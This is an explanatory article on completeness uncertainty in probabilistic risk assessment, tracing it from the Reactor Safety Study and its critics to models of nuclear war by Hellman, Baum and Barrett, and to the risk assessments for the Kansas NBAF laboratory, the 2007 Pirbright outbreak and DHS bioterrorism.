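# Completeness uncertainty in models of nuclear war, pandemics and AI catastrophe

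## What is completeness uncertainty?

Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about how much of the risk of a disaster comes from pathways that a risk model leaves out. A pathway is a sequence of events that leads to the disaster. The term comes from nuclear engineering, but the same problem arises whenever people estimate a probability from a list of pathways, as they now do for nuclear war, pandemics and AI catastrophes.

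Engineers call this way of estimating risk probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the pathways to a disaster, give each one a probability and a consequence, and combine them into an estimate of total risk. PRA suits disasters that have rarely or never happened, because past records can't show how frequent they are. The classic example is the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses American reactors. About 50 commercial plants of the relevant type were running at the time, and none had ever melted its fuel. The study used data on human error and on failures of pumps, pipes and valves to estimate how often a meltdown would happen. However, an estimate made this way covers only the pathways that the analysts listed.

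### How the trees work

PRA relies on two kinds of diagram. An event tree works forwards from a starting event, such as a burst pipe in a reactor's cooling system, to the possible outcomes, branching on questions such as whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the containment building holds. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster, or from the failure of a single system, to the combinations of events that could cause it, which the NRC's *Fault tree handbook* classes as a deductive method. The *Reactor Safety Study* used event trees to map the pathways and fault trees to estimate the probability that each system along the way would fail. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), regards combining the two as the study's key innovation.

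A toy fault tree is enough to show what happens when something is missing. Take an imaginary laboratory, with invented numbers, where the disaster at the top of the tree is the escape of a dangerous virus. The analysts list three pathways: an infected worker goes home (0.5% a year), contaminated air gets out through the ventilation (0.3%), or a mislabelled sample leaves in the post (0.2%). Any one of these is enough, so the three meet at an OR gate, a junction where the event above happens if at least one of the events below it happens. If the pathways are independent, the yearly chance of an escape is

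1 − (0.995 × 0.997 × 0.998) = 0.997%,

and with probabilities this small plain addition gives nearly the same answer, 1%.

Further down, the tree has AND gates, where the event above happens only if every event below it happens. For the virus to go home with a worker, a worker has to catch it (a 5% chance each year) and the laboratory's health checks have to miss the infection (a 10% chance). Multiplying the two gives the 0.5%.

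Now suppose nobody thought of a fourth pathway, burglary, which has a 0.4% chance a year. The true total is about 1.4%, but the model still gives 1%. Omitting a pathway under an OR gate always makes the total too low, because no pathway can have a negative probability.

Omitting a safeguard instead makes the model's estimate too high. Suppose the analysts forgot a rule that staff must isolate for two weeks after handling the virus, and that this rule fails in one in five cases where the health checks have already failed. The failure of isolation belongs under the AND gate as a third condition. Adding it lowers the probability of the infected-worker pathway from 0.5% to 0.1%, so the true total, leaving burglary aside, is 0.6% rather than the model's 1%.

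An incomplete model can err in either direction. If the analysts made both mistakes at once, the true figure would be 0.1% + 0.3% + 0.2% + 0.4% = 1%, and their estimate would be right by luck. Accounting for forgotten safeguards can at most reduce the analysts' 1% to zero, but nothing in the tree limits how much forgotten pathways could add.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Doubts about whether the list is complete are nearly as old as the method. Engineers at Bell Labs created fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme, and reactor engineers soon adopted them. Wellock recounts that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (the NRC's predecessor), objected that probability methods did not yet give adequate assurance that analysts had considered every way a reactor could fail. The estimates then in circulation also varied widely.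 One from the 1960s put a major accident at no more than one in 500 years of operation, while another was between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion.

The Atomic Energy Commission went ahead with a new study anyway in 1972, largely for political reasons. A report it had commissioned in 1957 described an accident with 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, but gave no firm probability for it. Opponents of nuclear power used that report effectively, and the agency wanted something to counter it. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the new study, which took three years and cost about four million dollars.

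His team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, while regulators had been using a figure of one in a million. The team also surprised people by finding that small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the risk than the dramatic accidents designers had planned for. Listing pathways carefully had revealed risk that expert intuition had missed.

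The study's team conceded that they could not prove their new list included every accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk. They were confident partly because a large release of radioactivity requires molten fuel, and they thought they knew which physical processes could melt it. This is a reasonable argument because it works backwards from the disaster instead of relying on analysts to imagine every sequence of failures that could cause it, but it is only as reliable as their understanding of the disaster.

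Members of Congress had misgivings about the work, and in 1977 the NRC set up a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The committee's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) is still a good statement of the problem. The committee accepted that mathematical completeness is "conceptually impossible" for event trees and fault trees, but thought this a weak criticism because nobody claims to have listed everything. The important question is whether analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions. The committee considered an omission significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

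The members disagreed on whether the *Reactor Safety Study* passed that test. In the three years since publication, nobody had found a new sequence big enough to double or triple the estimate. Some members concluded that unidentified sequences might add anything from a small increment to a small multiple of the study's result, but not a factor of ten. Others had a "nagging uncertainty", in the report's words, that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to so complex a system and be highly confident that the total probability of all sequences, known and unknown, was much lower than the limit that experience alone could establish. His doubt seems reasonable, because three years without a discovery is fairly weak evidence about a reactor that, by the study's own estimate, melts down once in 20,000 years.

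The committee could not say whether the study's core melt figure was too high or too low, for the same reasons as in the toy tree. The study had left out a safeguard by giving no credit for people improvising in an emergency, as staff at the Browns Ferry plant had done during a fire. That omission pushed the estimate up, while possible missing pathways and a weak treatment of shared causes pushed it down. The committee was sure only that the error bands were too narrow. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, was more comfortable with the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* estimates that they could be too optimistic by less than a factor of four, and considers them more likely to be pessimistic.

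The NRC sided with the committee. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the Commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of PRA in regulation. These positions are compatible because a tree with missing branches can still help an engineer compare the accident sequences it includes, even when its estimate of total risk shouldn't be trusted.

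### Three kinds of uncertainty

The vocabulary came a little later. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s, which divided uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, rather than from randomness, into three kinds. The NRC still uses this division in its current guidance, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017).

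Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in the tree. In the toy laboratory, the health checks might miss one infection in ten, or one in five. Analysts represent this uncertainty with probability distributions, using well-established methods.

Model uncertainty arises when something can be represented in several defensible ways and there is no consensus on which is right. A notorious example is the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate of the chance that three neighbouring control rods (which shut down the chain reaction) would all fail. That chance is about one in a trillion if rods fail independently, and about one in a million if one rod failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three. The study took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given a result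 hundreds of times higher.

Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about contributors to the risk that the model leaves out. Drouin and colleagues note that analysts usually treat completeness and model uncertainty less formally than parameter uncertainty. A risk estimate can therefore have a narrow, carefully calculated range even when the model omits major pathways.

Some of these omissions are deliberate. Analysts may leave out earthquakes because nobody has done the seismic study for that plant, accidents during shutdown because the budget ran out, or the effects of ageing equipment and bad management because there is no agreed way to model them. They may also leave out safeguards. One of the guidance's examples is a PRA that gives no credit to the main feedwater system, part of a plant's normal equipment for supplying water. Analysts can check whether a known omission could matter by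 making a deliberately pessimistic calculation. They can't do this for a pathway nobody has thought of, so regulators rely on other protections there, such as safety margins.

Complaints about completeness are often about known omissions rather than unknown pathways. Garrick (2018), who had worked on several of the pioneering reactor studies, judged in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* that incompleteness was the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out over all others. But engineers already know about nearly all of his examples: damage to roads and power lines around a stricken plant, accidents at several reactors at once, sabotage, and the ways a crew might recover control. Analysts know how to include more of this, he argued, and "we just choose not to", usually because the regulations don't require it. If he is right, money and effort would close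 a good part of the gap in reactor models, which makes it a much more tractable problem than unknown pathways. His verdict is not evidence of how large the unknown part is.

### Unknown and underappreciated risks

A risk model can include a pathway and still underestimate its probability. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, written for NASA by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, distinguishes two reasons why a system can be more dangerous than its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) suggests. Unknown risks come from pathways that nobody has identified, while underappreciated risks come from pathways that somebody identified but judged much less likely than they were.

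Their main examples are the two Space Shuttle disasters, both of which came from underappreciated risks. Before Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers knew that the rubber O-rings sealing its booster rockets could fail in the cold. Before Columbia was lost in 2003, they knew that insulating foam could come off the external tank and damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues blame overconfidence after a run of successful flights, and also poor validation, since nobody had adequately checked the models of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions. They think unknown risks played a small part because the Shuttle used fairly mature technology and was tested extensively before its first crewed flight. The unknown share would probably be larger for a technology without that history, but the Shuttle cases can't show how much larger.

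Under the NRC's three kinds of uncertainty, an underappreciated pathway that is already on the tree is a parameter or model problem, and adding branches will not fix it. The boundary blurs when analysts consider a pathway, decide that it is negligible and drop it. The *Reactor Safety Study* concluded that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the total risk, and Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced. If a later modeller had left fires out because of that conclusion, and the conclusion had been wrong, the omission would have been both known and underappreciated. The distinction may matter little to someone deciding whether to rely on the total, since the real risk is higher than the calculated one in either case. It matters a great deal for choosing a remedy, because searching for new pathways does not correct the estimates for known ones that everybody has dismissed.

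Three techniques might bound the gap. Analysts can add a residual branch, an "other" pathway for everything not on the list, and give it a probability. This idea goes back to an "other" category proposed by Garrick and his colleague Stan Kaplan. Analysts can also search deliberately for missing pathways, for instance with a red team (a group whose job is to find what the analysts or designers missed), and use what they find to judge how many remain. Or they can use past surprises to work out how far earlier estimates fell short, and increase the new estimate to match.

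## Which pathways do models of nuclear war leave out?

Most models of nuclear war leave out pathways on purpose. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) reviewed nearly 40 years of attempts to estimate the probability of nuclear war and found that they tend to cover particular pathways, such as a false alarm in a warning system. The one earlier attempt to estimate the total probability, from 1989, was purely mathematical and included no pathways. History is also of little help, because the only nuclear war was in 1945, when only one country had the weapons.

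### One crisis

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, made one of the narrowest estimates in 2008. He considered a single pathway, in which a crisis over Cuba like that of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles on the island, grows into a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. The pathway has four steps, and all of them have to happen, so he multiplied them as at an AND gate:

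yearly rate of war = 0.06 × 0.33 × P2 × P3

The first number, 0.06, is the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis. In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his Stanford University course, Hellman counts three such events in 50 years: the American missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a crisis, which gives the 0.33. P2 is the probability that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P3 is the probability that this use leads to full-scale war. Neither has ever happened in a Cuban crisis, so he gave each a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The lowest values give 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.02% a year, and the highest give 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.5% a year.

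Hellman calls this range "only a lower bound" because it leaves out every other cause of nuclear war. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reported that he also left out nuclear terrorism. But the range is a lower bound only if the four numbers are about right, and they may not be. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) argues that the first two should have had ranges as well, because with slightly different luck there might have been one starting event or five. The range for P2 comes from what people thought at the time. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at about 1%. If Bundy was right, the bottom of Hellman's range drops to 0.002% a year.

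Hellman had reason to discount Bundy because Kennedy's advisers did not know about two of the ways the crisis could have turned nuclear. Soviet submarines that American destroyers were forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes, and Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Hellman notes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a later book chapter, that the battlefield weapons came to light only in 1992 and the reported order to arm a torpedo only in 2002. A careful analyst in the White House in October 1962 could easily have missed both.

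Only one side knew about these pathways. This makes nuclear war unlike a reactor accident, where no opponent is hiding pathways from the engineers. Accounts differ on how much the torpedoes added to the risk. In one, the submarine's second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, vetoed a launch, but its communications officer later said that the crew never came close to firing on purpose.

In the same chapter, Hellman puts the risk from all causes at around 1% a year. Taken literally, this would mean pathways other than a Cuban crisis account for between 50% and 98% of the risk, but both estimates are too rough to make that range very reliable.

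### Launches on a false warning

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models pathways in which the United States or Russia mistakes something for a nuclear attack and launches missiles in what it believes is retaliation. It explicitly excludes deliberate first strikes and launches that leaders have not authorised.

Their fault tree follows the American alarm procedure, and they assume that Russia's is similar. When one kind of sensor, satellite or radar, picks up a possible missile, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to look into it. They held between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm the attack, operators call a Threat Assessment Conference. They held two a year in three of those years and none in the other four. If they then have high confidence in the warning, they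 call a Missile Attack Conference, where the president has to decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles can disrupt a response. There is no public record of the United States ever holding a Missile Attack Conference.

An alarm passes through these steps more easily in a crisis. In calm times, an ordinary false alarm has to show up on both kinds of sensor to reach the president. In a crisis, a warning from one kind is enough if the operators can't explain it in time. Barrett and colleagues calculate the chance that they can't as e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time it takes to explain an alarm. Their central figure for the time available to Russian leaders facing land-based missiles in a crisis is 16 minutes. If an alarm takes an average of 3.5 minutes to explain, the chance is about 1%. If the missiles seem to come from a submarine just off the coast,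 there is almost no time and the chance is close to 100%.

The tree's two types of alarm are "usual" false alarms and nuclear terrorist attacks that leaders blame on the other country. For each combination of alarm type and level of tension, the model multiplies the rate of alarms by the probability that one reaches the leaders and the probability that the leaders launch, and adds up the results. The paper gives two versions of the calculation, because it isn't clear that any leader would believe a warning in calm times.

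| Yearly probability of launch on a false warning | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm or in crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

Terrorism contributes little. In the first case, it produces alarms serious enough for a Missile Attack Conference at a median rate of 0.0006 a year, compared with 0.01 for the usual false alarms.

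The mean of 2% for this one family is twice Hellman's figure for all causes together, so at least one of the two is wrong. The error may well lie in the parameters. No leader has ever faced such an alarm during a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues treat every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. For calm times they have one case, a Norwegian rocket in 1995, when Russia's leaders did not launch. From this case, their formula gives an average launch probability of one in three, which seems very high for a president who has no other reason to expect an attack.

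The paper acknowledges that some of its inputs are probably too high, but that the total may be too low because the model leaves out many other ways the system could fail. As with the toy laboratory, there are errors in both directions and no way to tell which is larger. The alarm data were three decades old, because NORAD, the command that runs the American warning system, had stopped publishing alarm rates in the mid-1980s. The model assumes that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis, though the paper acknowledges that they might. Some details of terrorist pathways were left out partly to avoid helping anyone carry them out, and more research can't fix that kind of omission.

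The "usual" category is the most useful part of the model for dealing with completeness uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues used the yearly totals of alarms from 1977 to 1983, whatever their causes, instead of estimating how often each known cause, such as the moon, a faulty chip or a misplaced tape, would set one off. The totals therefore include any cause that set off an alarm in those years, even if nobody had imagined it in 1976. They also cover causes that nobody has imagined yet, as long as new causes keep turning up at about the old rate and their alarms look about as convincing as the old ones.

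The pooled count deals poorly with rare causes that produce unusually convincing alarms. Seven years of data have an 87% chance of missing something that happens once in 50 years. The count also covers only the alarms, so the steps that follow still depend on assumptions about how people would respond.

### Aiming at every pathway

Baum and colleagues tried to include every important pathway to a nuclear attack by one state on another, whether or not the target has nuclear weapons. They reviewed the literature, collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, and identified 14 pathways on two main branches.

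On the first branch, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack but feels threatened and strikes first. This branch has six pathways, because it can start with a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis short of war, and each of these can escalate intentionally or by accident. On the second branch, a state wrongly believes that another state has attacked it with nuclear weapons. Four of this branch's eight pathways begin with a real nuclear explosion that isn't an act of war: an unauthorised detonation, a terrorist group's home-made bomb, an accident at home or an accident abroad. The other four begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a nonmilitary event, human error or a technical glitch.

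Working from a grid like this has a real advantage. Two of the 14 pathways, accidental escalation from a proxy war and an accidental detonation on foreign soil, have no incidents in the dataset, so a list copied from history might have left them out. (The second may not be empty. The dataset puts the 1968 crash of an American nuclear bomber in Greenland under accidents on home soil, but Greenland is Danish territory.)

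The paper says that its 14 pathways cover "perhaps the entire range" and that others can add any that turn up later. It includes no residual branch for unidentified pathways. It also gives no total probability, on the grounds that this would take too much guesswork. If someone fills in the numbers, the total will cover only the pathways identified so far, and will be too low if any are missing.

The two main branches come close to making the list complete by themselves. A state that uses nuclear weapons first either believes that it is already under nuclear attack or does not, and if the branches were defined in exactly this way, they would cover every first use by a state. But the first branch is narrower, because it requires the state to feel threatened. The bombing of Hiroshima fits only if the expected losses from invading Japan count as a threat, since the United States was winning the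 war. Both branches also depend on what the state believes, which requires someone whose beliefs count as the state's. The paper acknowledges that an unauthorised launch, for instance by officers on a submarine, falls in a grey area between the two. A terrorist bomb that provokes no state to launch is outside the model, because the model defines nuclear war as an attack by one state on another.

The bigger difficulty comes with the numbers. Baum and colleagues write the total rate as

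λ = λT × PT + λF × PF

where λT is the yearly rate of events that could provoke a deliberate first strike, PT is the probability that one of them does, and λF and PF are the same two quantities for false beliefs of being under attack. To estimate λF, someone still has to list or count the causes of false beliefs. Suppose a hacker fakes an attack on a warning system. This would presumably go under "technical glitch", but the past rate of chip failures is a poor guide to what hackers will do. The pathway would have a place on the tree, and the estimate could still leave out nearly all of its risk.

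### What an earlier list would have contained

Baum and colleagues used the 60 incidents to find the 14 pathways, so the incidents can't show whether the list of pathways is complete. A better test is to take an incident and ask which pathways an analyst would have listed before it happened. The accounts of the four incidents below also come from Baum and colleagues.

On 9 November 1979, a technician loaded a training tape into a live NORAD computer, and the screens showed a major Soviet attack. Missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off. Radar and satellites showed nothing, and the Threat Assessment Conference ended after six minutes. An earlier list of pathways to nuclear war would surely have included human error. It could also have included this particular error, because a similar one had happened in October 1962. A satellite had appeared while a test tape was running,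 and radar operators had reported a missile heading for Florida.

Barbara Marsh, whose 1985 thesis supplied the alarm data that Barrett and colleagues used, calculated how often radar and satellites would raise false alarms at the same time. According to Baum, she assumed about one false alarm a year and a window of 27 minutes while a land-based missile is in flight, and got once in 20,000 years. That is correct if the two systems fail independently. But an analyst who considered only sensors would have missed a more important pathway, in which the tape put an attack on the screens without either system raising a false alarm. The sensors then served as a safeguard, because they showed that nothing was coming.

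The June 1980 incident is the easiest to foresee. A single faulty computer chip repeatedly set off alerts at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, and crews prepared for take-off. Fault trees are best at handling component failures, so an engineer would almost certainly have listed this one, though perhaps with too low a probability.

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a bear set off an intruder alarm at an air defence site in Duluth, Minnesota. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the launch klaxon sounded instead of the intruder alarm, and nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway. Nobody would have listed a bear as a possible cause of nuclear war, but any intruder would have had the same effect. An engineer who traced the alarm circuits might have found that an intruder in Minnesota could launch aircraft in Wisconsin. The fault tree by Barrett and colleagues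 has no place for the incident, because no sensor had reported a missile. Baum and colleagues classify it as a crisis that escalates by accident, although it looks just as much like a false alarm.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar picked up a rocket off Norway that resembled a submarine-launched missile. Russian forces went on full alert, and President Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the suitcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. The rocket was a scientific one, and Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, so people had clearly thought of this pathway. But the message never reached the radar operators. Radar operators had also missed a warning in 1962, when the facility that should have told them about a satellite was busy with other crisis work. A list of pathways written before the 1995 incident would probably have included this one but put too much trust in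 advance notice as a safeguard.

Most of this risk looks more underappreciated than unknown. After the 1979 alarm, a State Department official wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and complained of complacency about them. However, these incidents all became public, and three of the four are American. Baum and colleagues expect they found a larger share of American incidents than of others, because the United States is relatively open. The pathways that would have surprised an analyst most may still be government secrets, as the Soviet torpedoes once were.

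### How close did they come?

A near miss adds to the estimated risk only if it came close to causing a nuclear war. Baum and colleagues describe a long disagreement about this. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose 1993 history is one of their sources for the incidents involving the tape, the chip and the bear, argued that accidents, false alarms and inadvertent escalation could start a nuclear war. He was responding to Kenneth Waltz, who thought deterrence made the probability close to zero. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, reviewed the close calls in 2017 and concluded that none since the Second World War had come close to nuclear war.

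The two sides can agree about λF, the rate of false beliefs, and disagree about PF, the chance that a false belief leads to a launch. Sagan's view implies that the safeguards that ended these incidents could have failed, while Tertrais's implies that they were reliable and that anyone who treats each incident as almost a war mistakenly leaves out a safeguard. The tape incident partly supports Tertrais, since independent sensors exposed the error within minutes. The submarine incident supports Sagan only if the more alarming of the two accounts is correct. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, a report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, also treats it as arguable whether the close calls of the Cuban crisis can be used to estimate the risk.

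Baum and colleagues don't take a side, which is one reason they give no total. The dispute matters less to whether the list is complete, because an incident can reveal a new pathway even if it stopped far short of war. It does affect how much a missing pathway would add to the total. If Tertrais is right about the known pathways, an unknown one would probably face reliable safeguards too, unless it bypassed them.

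### The National Academies and later work

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a report by the US National Academies, sorts pathways into classes. Its three classes for nuclear terrorism are an improvised nuclear bomb, a device that exposes people to radioactive material, and sabotage of a nuclear facility. The report describes its classes as examples that overlap and are "not collectively exhaustive". It was meant to assess methods and did not have to produce its own risk estimate.

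The follow-up, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), is more demanding. It requires a reliable analysis to include a realistic and "in principle complete" description of all the ways the outcome could happen. The Lewis committee had asked only for reasonable assurance that the omissions from reactor studies were small. Hellman's model and the one by Barrett and colleagues clearly fall short of the newer standard, as the modellers themselves would agree. Whether the 14 pathways meet it depends on what "in principle" means. They do if it is enough that a modeller could add any missing pathway later, but the standard then offers little protection against pathways nobody has found yet.

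*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) shows how to list every pathway within a narrow frame. Its three workshops brought together 36 nuclear specialists, forecasters and other experts to consider hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis starts with 25 deaths, and the worst outcome is a nuclear attack on a US state. In between are four thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, and nuclear use by the United States. A crisis can cross or skip each threshold, which gives 16 pathways to the worst outcome. The experts had to estimate the chance of each step up, and could add branches that skipped steps.

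Most experts concentrated on one pathway. On average, an expert's numbers implied a 70–75% chance that a war reaching the worst outcome would get there by that expert's favourite pathway, compared with about 6% if all 16 were equally likely. But for each crisis, the dozen or so experts in the room had between five and eight different favourites. In one North Korean crisis, one expert was almost certain that the war would jump straight to an attack on a US state, while another was certain that it would cross every threshold in turn. A tree built around one expert's main pathway would have left out pathways that several of the others considered most likely.

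None of this work includes a separate pathway for AI in nuclear command systems. In the model by Baum and colleagues, an AI system that misread radar data would count as a technical glitch, and one that gave leaders bad advice in a crisis might count as accidental escalation, but incidents from 1945 to 2018 are little help in estimating how often either would happen. The 16 pathways in the 2025 workshops are sequences of thresholds that don't specify a cause, so a war that began with an AI error would follow one of them. The estimates would include that risk only if the experts had thought of it when they chose their numbers.

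## Which pathways do models of pandemics and laboratory escapes leave out?

Models of laboratory escapes cover buildings, equipment and staff, so they should be easier to complete than models of nuclear war. The clearest test is the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF), a US government laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, for research on dangerous animal diseases. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed its risks in 2010 and 2012, before construction, and a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed both assessments. The main worry was foot-and-mouth disease, because it spreads very fast among cattle and pigs, though it rarely harms people, and Kansas is a hub of the American livestock industry.

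### Two estimates for one laboratory

In 2010, DHS called the risk "extremely low" compared with the risk of the virus arriving from somewhere else, but it had not estimated that second risk. It also hadn't added up its own figures over the laboratory's planned 50-year life. According to the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, those figures implied a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and infect animals outside, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

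The committee thought the true risk could well be higher, because the assessment had missed some pathways. One of the most important was the daily washing of large-animal pens, which anyone who had worked in such a laboratory would have known about. The room is the main barrier to escape in these pens, so washing would put far more virus into the air than DHS had assumed.

The more thorough 2012 assessment used event trees and covered 142 events, including natural disasters, yet its total was far lower. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* (2012) compares the two assessments.

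| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over 50 years | nearly 70% | 0.11% |
| Risk per year | about 2.4% | about 0.002% (1 in 46,000) |
| Main pathways | contaminated objects, workers without respirators | earthquakes and tornadoes |
| Omissions the reviewers named | washing of pens, veterinary clinics next door, staff moving between sites | leaks outside containment, power failures, some human errors, most work in the highest-security suite |

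The yearly risk fell by a factor of about 1,100. A longer list of pathways should raise the total, as including burglary did in the toy laboratory, so the fall must have come from added safeguards and lower probabilities.

One of the safeguards was a rule that staff working with infected animals must always wear respirators. Workers without respirators had accounted for about half of the 2010 risk. Even perfect respirators would therefore explain only a halving of the yearly risk, which lowers the 50-year figure from 70% to about 45%.

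The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012) suggests that DHS may have introduced the respirator rule because of the 2010 assessment's result. Other foot-and-mouth laboratories had decided that respirators were unnecessary because showering and changing clothes seemed to be enough. If they were right, the 2010 assessment had probably exaggerated this pathway. DHS also assumed that respirators would fail 2.5% of the time, but the study it cited, of workers after Hurricane Katrina, found a failure rate of around 75%.

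More complete building plans may explain some of the rest. But the committee also blamed optimistic rates of human error, low estimates of how much virus was available to escape, and the assumption that failures happen independently. An event tree multiplies such numbers together, so three numbers that are each ten times too low would make the result 1,000 times too low, which is nearly the whole difference between the two assessments.

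The figure for ordinary operations fell even further than the total. DHS now considered natural disasters about 20 times more likely than staff or equipment to release the virus. If that ratio applies to the totals, the risk from ordinary operations was about one in a million a year, more than 20,000 times lower than in 2010. Natural disasters made up nearly all of the new estimate, and theirs were the only figures the committee thought were too high, partly because DHS had ignored how strong the building would be.

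The reviewers called the list of 142 events nearly complete, but also said they were "not confident" that it covered all the critical escape pathways. DHS had consulted experts but had not explained how it chose the events. The trees assumed that each safety system either works fully or fails completely, so they had no branch for a filter that works badly. DHS considered only the handling of large animals in the suite meant for the most dangerous pathogens, in effect treating all other work there as free of risk.

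Nobody could list some pathways in 2012, such as the ways staff might break operating procedures, because DHS had put off writing the detailed procedures, training and emergency plans until the building was further along. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning as Related to the Risk* warns that the assessment may therefore have missed some of the risks.

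The committee found the building's design sound but the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects". It gave no estimate of its own, but noted that risks this low would be out of line with those of most complex industrial systems. The government went ahead with the project and held an opening ceremony in 2023. The reviews show that both assessments left out pathways, but most of the change between the two estimates seems to have come from the numbers used rather than the pathways included.

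### The drains at Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on two farms near Pirbright in Surrey, England. The Institute for Animal Health, a research institute, and the vaccine maker Merial shared a site at Pirbright. They were the only organisations in the country authorised to handle the live virus, and both had been using the strain that infected the cattle.

*Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) reported that inspectors had found no defects in the laboratories' main safety features, such as air filters and negative pressure. The virus most likely escaped from old pipes outside the laboratories, which carried their liquid waste to a shared treatment plant. Merial disinfected its waste before discharging it, but it handled so much virus that some probably survived. The pipes very probably leaked, and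 contractors' vehicles may then have carried contaminated soil to the first infected farm.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also investigated, and concluded that broken pipes, heavy rain and a lack of biosecurity measures had combined to cause the outbreak, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published (UPDATED)* (2007). On a fault tree these three causes would be inputs to an AND gate, and an analyst who considered only the laboratories would have missed all of them.

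But government inspectors had already recognised that live virus might reach the pipes, so the pipes officially counted as part of the containment. Nobody seems to have inspected them regularly and thoroughly. The two organisations and the government had discussed replacing them for several years without finding the money. Merial's site director agreed that there was probably live virus in the waste, while the institute's safety officer apparently didn't know. A separate fault tree for each organisation could easily have stopped where its own drain met the shared one.

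Spratt stressed that there was no experimental evidence of live virus in the pipes or the soil, and that the cause might never be established. Such uncertainty makes it harder to learn from past escapes, because investigators may know that an escape happened without knowing which pathway to add to the tree.

Both Kansas assessments came after Pirbright and included liquid waste as a pathway. However, leaks outside containment were among the branches missing from the 2012 trees, and waste treatment was among the systems that DHS treated as either working or broken. A leaking drain therefore had no obvious place in the liquid-waste pathway.

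### A fixed list of bioterrorism agents

DHS had already used a much larger event tree for its first national assessment of bioterrorism, in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 pathogens that terrorists might use by expected deaths. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, part of a critical review from 2008, explains that DHS analysed each pathogen separately and considered no attack that combined several. The largest of the 28 trees, one for each pathogen, had 192,928 scenarios. Despite this detail, the model in effect assigned a risk of zero to any pathogen missing from the list.

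*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008) reports that 27 of the agents in the DHS assessment were natural pathogens and only one was engineered, which is a very small sample of possible engineered threats. Parnell, Borio and their colleagues, who had all served on the review committee, considered bioengineering to be within reach of small groups.

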